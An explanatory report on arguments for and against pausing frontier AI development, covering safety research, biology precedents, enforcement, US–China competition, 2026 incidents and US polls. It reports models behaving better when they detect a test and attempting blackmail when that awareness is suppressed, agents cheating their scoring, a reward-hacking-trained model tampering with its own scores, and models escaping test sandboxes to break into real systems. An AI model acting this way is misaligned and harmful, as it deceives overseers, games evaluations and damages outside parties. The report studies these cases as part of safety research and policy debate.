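People who want to slow AI also disagree about *P*. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance safety research. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, because he doubts researchers will know with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe within a year or two. Yudkowsky and Soares would wait even longer. Because nobody has done this research yet, none of them can show how much is enough.

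The calculation treats every year of safety research as equally useful, which is probably wrong. Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If researchers learn twice as much from a year spent on the newest models as from a year spent on older ones, the years lost to catch-up count double. For a two-year pause with *f* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.5, this eliminates the half-year gain. Bostrom argues for pausing late rather than early for the same reason.

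A pause can be useful for more than safety research. Even when *f* is only 0.2, the pause in this example delays dangerous systems by a year and a half, and governments could use that time to pass laws or improve computer security. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a similar argument from Sam Altman, who said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new AI capabilities.

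### Differential development

Someone who accepts the arguments for both research and a pause may prefer differential development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Bostrom proposed the idea in the early 2000s, arguing that people may be unable to prevent a technology but can often affect the order in which technologies arrive. In AI, for example, it would be better to have a reliable test for deception before companies build models that can deceive people well. Funders can pursue this without a pause by paying for more safety research, but a limit on capability research would free up chips and staff for it.

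Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company might shift computing power away from capability research. In their made-up example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 4% on other research, including safety research. After the change, capability research gets 19% and other research 11%, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. The computing power available for safety research would nearly triple, but the research would probably not go three times as fast, because it also needs people and good ideas. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay when AI begins to improve itself very rapidly by about a year. They think this would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

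The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a more conditional version in Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Government would first define when automated AI research becomes likely to cause severe harm. If companies crossed that threshold, government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The paper also recommends developing technology that helps society withstand disruption, which companies and governments could do even if nobody slowed capability research. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing research this way would do more good than harm, partly because a government might carry it out badly.

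Both plans need a way to tell capability research from safety research. Larsen and Dean count any computing work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that they cannot give a precise definition and that many cases are borderline. Under their rule, the training methods that turn an unruly model into a helpful assistant would probably count towards the cap. Some interpretability research might count too, if it helped a company find and fix weaknesses in its models.

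A stricter rule lowers *f* because it catches more of the work that safety researchers want to do. With a looser rule, companies can relabel capability research as safety research and continue it during the pause, so the pause delays AI progress less. A cap handles this better than a complete ban, since companies can still do mixed work within their allowance and have to choose which of it matters most. Larsen and Dean argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter as long as nobody can use the exempt computing power for work that makes AI much more capable. That standard is sensible, but someone has to apply it to thousands of separate computing jobs. Larsen and Dean suggest using a mixture of AI systems and people.

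### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice halted part of their own field. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. These experiments involved giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or inserting DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses. The rest of molecular biology carried on, including less worrying work with recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the research with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

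During those seven months scientists learned mainly how to rank experiments by risk and how to contain them. Most of the evidence about whether the experiments were dangerous came later, from years of research under containment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules for the research it funded, and it began to relax them at the end of the decade, as the early fears failed to come true. So the Asilomar precedent supports a short halt to particular experiments, but it also supports the view that people learn about a danger by studying it.

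The second case concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities, for instance to find out which mutations would help it spread. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Scientists could still study natural strains and track outbreaks, and the pause did not apply to work without US government funding. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten resume. Some of these concerned MERS, which was then a new and often fatal disease.

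During the pause, the government commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits and took advice from a biosecurity board. The board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Officials ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The procedure was better, but they still had no firm estimate of the risk, partly because laboratories kept poor records of accidents. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

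In both cases people could describe the dangerous experiments in advance by naming the virus or gene. AI developers cannot always tell what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a pause on AI training has to rely on cruder measures, such as computing power. Biologists were also easier to restrain, because most depended on public funding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but argues that scientific rivals may hold back while commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

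### Enforcing a pause

Companies have strong reasons to break a voluntary agreement. As 80,000 Hours points out, a company that holds back for even a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

David Karpf, a critic of technology companies, doubts that outside evaluators would solve this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also thinks it telling that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slowdown, and argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the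 industry should not police itself. Amodei has partly accepted this objection. His November essay calls for laws that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have so far not received all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

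A government with the power to impose penalties would still have to discover violations. The main way around nearly any limit is to do the forbidden work on computers that nobody is monitoring, according to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. This applies even to rules that do not mention computing power. A company could respect a waiting period on its declared machines, for example, while using the new model for research on hidden ones. Lifland proposes that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In the version that Larsen and Dean describe, a company would:

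1. record every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the time it took;
2. sort the jobs into capability research and everything else;
3. publish the share of computing power that went to each use.

Auditors would then have to make sure that no chips were missing from the records. This seems feasible for companies that own huge data centres, where inspectors can count the machines. But nobody has yet tested it at that scale, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

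Some people would prefer a slowdown that takes effect only when it is needed. A developer would have to persuade outside auditors that each new model was safe, and stop if it could not. This compromise between continuing and pausing depends on the understanding that everyone agrees is missing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and their approval might become a formality. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. A fixed limit on computing power avoids the problem because auditors can check it without understanding the model, though it will also delay some models that would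 have been harmless.

### Competition with China

Many people who could accept a slowdown in principle reject one that would let China overtake the United States. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports on an essay in which Amodei argues that democracies need as large a lead over autocracies as possible because it gives them room to slow down. He also mentions a global pause but thinks an agreement on one is unlikely. President Trump dismissed calls for a government slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

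If American developers with a six-month lead stop for two years while Chinese developers continue at the same speed, dangerous systems arrive at most six months later than they otherwise would. *D* is then at least a year and a half, so safety research would have to run at more than 75% of its normal rate during the pause to gain anything. China would also have the most capable systems when the pause ended. A pause by one country therefore gains little once it has lasted longer than that country's lead.

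That example assumes Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which the AI Futures Project disputes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less capable models to learn from and fewer good techniques to steal. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, and China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. If the agencies are right, an American pause would slow China too, though nobody knows by how much. Zvi also doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier very far on their own.

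Grace questions whether the competition is a normal arms race, in which one country can pull ahead and win. If AI systems develop goals that conflict with human interests, the winner may be the AI itself, according to a summary of Grace (2023), *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*. Either country would then gain nothing by getting there first. Whether someone finds this argument persuasive depends on how likely they think it is that developers will lose control. A person who thinks that very unlikely, but worries a great deal about Chinese power, will not be persuaded.

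Lifland accepts that America cannot slow down alone for as long as he thinks necessary, because its lead is much too short. He wants an American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint agreement. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

Such an agreement may be hard to reach while one side is trying to hold the other back. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked the US government to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, but also said that all parties should work together on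 AI. Public statements like these are weak evidence of what either government would sign. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Amodei opposes a pause by America alone because he fears authoritarian states, but that doesn't settle whether he would support one that China joined. Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. If Amodei said yes, he and the people who want a halt would mostly disagree about whether countries can check that the others are complying. Zvi suspects Amodei would say no, because he also believes that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

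## What AI development in 2025 and 2026 shows about both arguments

The argument that safety requires research is stronger if researchers are learning more about AI systems and need the newest models to do it. Evidence that companies are building systems faster than they can make them safe would support a pause. Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support both arguments. Companies also imposed several short pauses on themselves during this period.

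### Finding what a model leaves unsaid

In April 2025, Amodei described how Anthropic's researchers had traced the steps a model took to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". By July 2026, researchers at the company had a more general method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes their attempt to list the concepts active inside a model at any moment, including those missing from its answer.

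A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The method, called the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

1. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in its numbers would alter the numbers in the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points.
2. They average this effect over 1,000 different texts, which leaves the model's general tendencies and removes the peculiarities of any one text.
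3. They apply the average to the numbers that a new text produces and get a score for every word the model knows.

The scores are roughly *W* × *J* × *h*, where *h* is the layer's list of numbers, *J* is the averaged effect, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final numbers into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those the model's current state makes it most likely to produce, now or later.

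In one trial, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another trial, they asked it to think of a sport. The lens showed "soccer", and when they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

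They then split the model's internal representations of various concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representations. When they replaced that part with another concept's, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest. The lens therefore picks out a small part of the model's activity that strongly affects its answers.

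The most important result for safety came from a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's emails. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs. However, in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for such words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

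The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. But some of its good behaviour depended on signs that nobody would really be hurt. Anthropic worried in 2023 that a model might pass hard safety tests while only appearing safe. Researchers can now detect at least one form of this.

Anthropic invited outside comment, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, considered it an important step towards interpretability (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Neel Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave a more detailed assessment in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He accepted the main finding but expects the lens to miss some concepts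 and raise many false alarms. He would use it to suggest what to investigate, and thinks almost no existing interpretability method can reliably flag everything important in a model. He also expects the lens's errors to matter more when researchers alter a model's internals than when they only read them. The blackmail result depends on such alterations, so the 7% figure is less secure than the lens readings.

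Gurnee and colleagues did not need Anthropic's newest models. They mainly used Sonnet 4.5, checked their key results on two models of the same generation, and did some further work on the later Opus 4.6. By then the company also had Mythos 5, a much more capable model. Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that the lens was available for 12 open models by 10 July.

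A model can be too small for this method, though. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that one forum user could not reproduce it on GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on request. Researchers need reasonably capable models for this work, but a pause on training would leave them plenty of models to study.

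### Using AI to make AI safer

AI systems can also do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten common faults in AI models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they had to correct were small and openly available, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

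An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program tested the outcome. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

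(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares from three to five tests using a geometric mean. Because this mean multiplies the shares together, a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For each of the ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents did not know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

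That comparison gives the agents an advantage. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. They see the agents as a cheap source of ideas for humans to refine, since the agents cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150.

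The experiment somewhat supports Belrose's hope that developers can use one generation of models to make the next one safe. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a standard index. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an automated safety audit covering the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72%. Only Anthropic could run this trial, because nobody else had the unfinished model.

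More capable agents will probably speed up this kind of safety research, which is a reason to want better models. But researchers could still use Opus 4.8 during a pause on training, and they have many other faults to try it on.

The agents also improved models' behaviour more than they improved anyone's understanding of it. A training method can make a model lie less without showing why it lied. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much safety research involves questions whose answers people cannot easily check. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a company could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

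Chen and colleagues chose faults with measurable results partly to avoid this problem. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Because feedback on capability is easier to obtain, they also expect that safety may improve more slowly than capability as the remaining faults get harder to measure, an outcome that people who want a pause also fear.

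### Harm from testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which does not name them.

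On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real computer systems in three incidents, also during cybersecurity tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes this as actual rather than potential harm. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

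These tests were safety research. Before releasing a model, developers switch off some of its safeguards to find out how much damage it could do. The incidents therefore show that safety research on highly capable models can itself cause harm, but not that companies should stop testing. If a company released an untested model, its customers might be the first to discover the danger.

A pause on releases would not have prevented the incident at OpenAI, because it mainly involved a research model that the company used only internally. A pause on training might have prevented it if the pause had begun before OpenAI trained that model. A halt to all AI research would have stopped the tests.

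Lack of knowledge was only part of the cause of these incidents. OpenAI missed several warning signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier and that the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. In Anthropic's three incidents, an outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, a mistake that more research into how models work would not have prevented.

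Still, a model that reliably respected limits would have done no harm even with an open connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models. They may have explained away evidence that the systems they had reached were real, and they would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults before. In a later assessment, the company said it could not find a single root cause and that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

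Most of this evidence comes from the companies. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour began in the spring, so outsiders have checked the events of that one week much more closely than how the problem developed. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review.

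### What researchers learned from the incidents

Anthropic suspected that flaws in training had contributed. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and an automatic scorer rewards success. Some tasks have faults that let a model earn the reward without doing the work, and exploiting these faults is called reward hacking. Anthropic thought a model that learned to cheat in this way might also become more likely to do harm elsewhere.

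To test this, researchers trained a model in the same class as Opus on 80 real sets of practice tasks with such faults. They put it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents, with another AI model imitating the outside world. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems. It also tampered with its own scoring. The original model and several models Anthropic had released did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

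This is good evidence that faulty practice tasks can make a model more dangerous, though Anthropic does not think they were the only cause of the incidents. The experiment needed a capable model and the company's private training tasks, so it supports the claim that some safety research has to happen inside frontier companies. In 2023 Anthropic planned to train bad traits into models too weak to do harm, but this experiment used a capable Opus-class model.

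OpenAI used its incident to design a new test, in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while the newer Astra never did. That may be real progress in a more capable model. But the blackmail experiment shows that a model can behave better when its internal state indicates that it is being tested, so Astra's result doesn't prove that it would behave as well outside a test.

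Anthropic's account also contains some of the clearest evidence for slowing down. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could check them, and cheating and faulty set-ups were appearing faster than staff could remove them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt its checking process. It found problems in more than 10% of the sets of tasks it was using for production models, and returned those sets to use only after fixing them. This short halt to one kind of work let safety checks catch up, although Anthropic admits that some flawed tasks still got through afterwards.

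### What the companies' pauses stopped

After the July incidents, both companies halted more of their work. OpenAI described its measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic described its own on 31 August. The table also draws on OpenAI's update of 1 September.

| Company and work halted | How long | Did it stop safety testing? | Latest position in these accounts |
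|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, with each type of work reviewed separately | Yes, where tests needed these tools | Some work had resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | No | Resumed |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | No | Resumed, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
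| OpenAI: Astra training and tests that did not meet new security rules | From August | Yes | Returning in stages on 18 August, with safety work first |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Yes | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly | Yes | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks | No | Mostly resumed, but some still on hold on 31 August |

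Both companies therefore stopped some safety testing, as opponents of a pause predict, but they stopped because the tests had become dangerous, not because of a badly written regulation. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, which suggests that a company can shorten the interruption if it chooses to. Even with that priority, OpenAI could not keep all of its safety research going.

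Fortune reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and its customer products. The pauses applied to particular jobs and were much narrower than the halt to training that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

The companies used the time mainly to improve security and monitoring. Anthropic built a detector that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check beforehand that their environments were properly closed. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and expanded its monitoring of models' internal activity and actions. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A company in a close race might be tempted to cut this continuing expense.

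Starting in April, before the incidents became public, Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. In the earlier calculation, transfers like these could raise *f*, the relative rate of safety research during a pause, above 1, while stopping safety tests lowers it. Neither company has published enough to show which effect was larger that summer.

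The two companies also acted separately. OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. Outsiders learned about most of these halts only when the companies chose to describe them, so a rival could not have relied on them when deciding whether to slow down.

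The August pauses are also a poor guide to a long halt across the industry. They lasted only weeks, too short for much unused computing power to build up or for researchers to exhaust what they could learn from existing models. OpenAI began slowing its work on Astra on 7 August, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as possibly a first for a frontier company. By 1 September OpenAI was planning to make the model available soon. Neither company lost its ability to do safety research in August, the danger Anthropic had cited in February, but a few weeks of partial pauses were very unlikely to cause that.

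## Polls on pausing or slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults that the polling company YouGov conducted for CBS News a week earlier. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and people generally preferred to slow it down.

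Those two polls cover three attitudes that news reports often merge:

- **Too fast** is a judgement about speed. People can hold it without wanting anyone to do anything.
- **Slow down** is a wish for companies or governments to act, while the work continues at a lower speed.
- **Stop** means halting some defined work, either for a time, as in a pause, or for good.

The polls below all come from the United States, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

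### Too fast

Polls from earlier in 2026 produced almost the same figure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll for *The Economist* that ended on 1 June.

These figures are less similar than they look, because the pollsters treated undecided people differently. In Pew's survey, 16% chose "not sure". About 12% gave none of the three main answers in YouGov's survey, compared with about 1% in AP-NORC's. Among people who chose one of the three, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's survey, 74% in YouGov's and 65% in AP-NORC's. Perhaps many undecided people choose "about right" when a pollster doesn't offer an option like "not sure". The samples also differed, and opinion may have changed between February and September, so these three polls aren't enough to determine how much each factor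 mattered.

Some poll questions about the speed of AI development measure people's expectations rather than their approval. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% less fast. TechRadar covered the study under a headline about most Americans thinking that AI is moving too fast, apparently based on this result, although someone surprised by the speed of AI could also be pleased about it.

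A person can also think AI is moving too fast without asking anyone to slow it down, either from fear that China would gain or from resignation. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job, but said he could do nothing to control AI and that it was going to evolve.

About eight in ten people in AP-NORC's survey considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half thought the same about promoting technological innovation. The question did not cover how to keep AI under control, which could mean more safety research, a slower pace or both, so the result does not support either side of the debate.

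### Slow down

Several polls have found more support for slowing AI development than AP-NORC, Pew or YouGov found for the view that AI is moving too fast. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% of respondents to the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% favoured rapid progress despite possible mistakes. Demand Progress, a campaign group, cites a Gallup finding that 80% want the government to put AI safety first even if this slows development.

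All three questions pair slower progress with something people want anyway, such as safety or fewer mistakes. Someone who picks the careful answer accepts a delay for the sake of safety, but might be happy with today's speed if companies could be careful without slowing down. The results are good evidence that most Americans would accept slower AI development, but weaker evidence that most want it for its own sake. The Fox News question also gave an attractive reason for the faster option, competition with China, and respondents still preferred the slower one by about four to one.

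In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI policy. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the public seemed much more cautious than the elite.

Most people in the CBS News poll also thought that the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive, and must do so faster than China. Those who wanted both to slow down and to develop AI faster than China may have meant that America should give up some of its lead to be more careful, which is close to what Amodei proposes. They may also have assumed that China would slow down too, or never compared their two answers. If American companies could not slow down without falling behind, these people would have to choose between the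 two, and a question about slowing down alone cannot show which they would choose.

Respondents wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

### Stop

Most people support stopping some kinds of AI, but few want to stop AI altogether. Support depends on what would stop and for how long.

The clearest question about a pause comes from the survey company Verasight, which put it to 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. It told them that some experts wanted developers to stop work for a time on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks", until the rules were stronger. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the full range of answers:

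| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36.1% |
| Somewhat favour | 30.6% |
| Not sure | 16.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11.3% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.0% |

In total, 67% were in favour and 16% against. Strong supporters alone outnumbered all opponents by more than two to one. However, the question covered only very advanced systems, so people could support the pause without expecting to lose any product they used. The pause could also end once regulations became stronger, even if nobody understood AI any better, so some supporters may mainly have wanted the regulations. The phrase "some experts" may also have increased support by giving the proposal some authority without indicating that other experts disagree.

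In autumn 2025, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. Before answering, respondents had read descriptions of advanced AI, rated its possible benefits and risks, and learned that its supporters promise great benefits while its critics warn of serious dangers. Their answers may therefore differ from what they would have said without this briefing.

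In the same survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Support for this and support for a pause add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. Taken literally, the two policies conflict, because companies cannot develop AI slowly while development is paused. Many people probably approved of caution in general and would accept either policy. Reporting only the support for a pause would make them look more committed to a halt than they were.

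Respondents to the survey also gave their views on developing superhuman AI, meaning systems far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% thought developers should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Both groups oppose building it now, but the second would allow it if safety research succeeded. Like the signatories of the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, the second group therefore has a reason to want that research to continue.

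In September 2026, Data for Progress, a polling firm and progressive think tank, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. According to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. The poll asked about the ban and the pause in one question. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it.

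Respondents who liked only one half of the bill had to accept or reject all of it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 30% wanted a permanent ban when they could choose to wait for proof of safety instead, so many of the 68% who supported the bill may have done so mainly for its temporary pause. This is only a likely explanation, because the surveys used different samples and took place a year apart.

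Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in a September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll by Bryson Gillette, in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of the 58% might accept superintelligence from an international scientific organisation, since respondents to the firm's 2025 survey preferred such organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI.

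Objections to data centres are a poor measure of any of these attitudes, though Common Dreams treats local opposition to them as consistent with support for the Sanders bill. In YouGov's May–June poll, 60% opposed building data centres in their own community, but only 48% thought new ones were bad for the country. At least some local opponents must not have objected to data centres elsewhere, so they were not trying to slow AI nationally.

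### The polls side by side

Quotation marks in this table show the pollsters' own words, and the other questions are paraphrases.

| Date | Sample | Pollster and sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | AP-NORC | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Late Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Bryson Gillette | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
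| 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults | YouGov for CBS News | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slowing preferred; very few for stopping completely |
| Sept 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Poll for Alex Bores's organisation (advocacy) | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes |
| Early Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Data for Progress (advocacy) | Temporary pause on advanced AI, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
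| 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | YouGov for *The Economist* | Is AI advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly? | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly |
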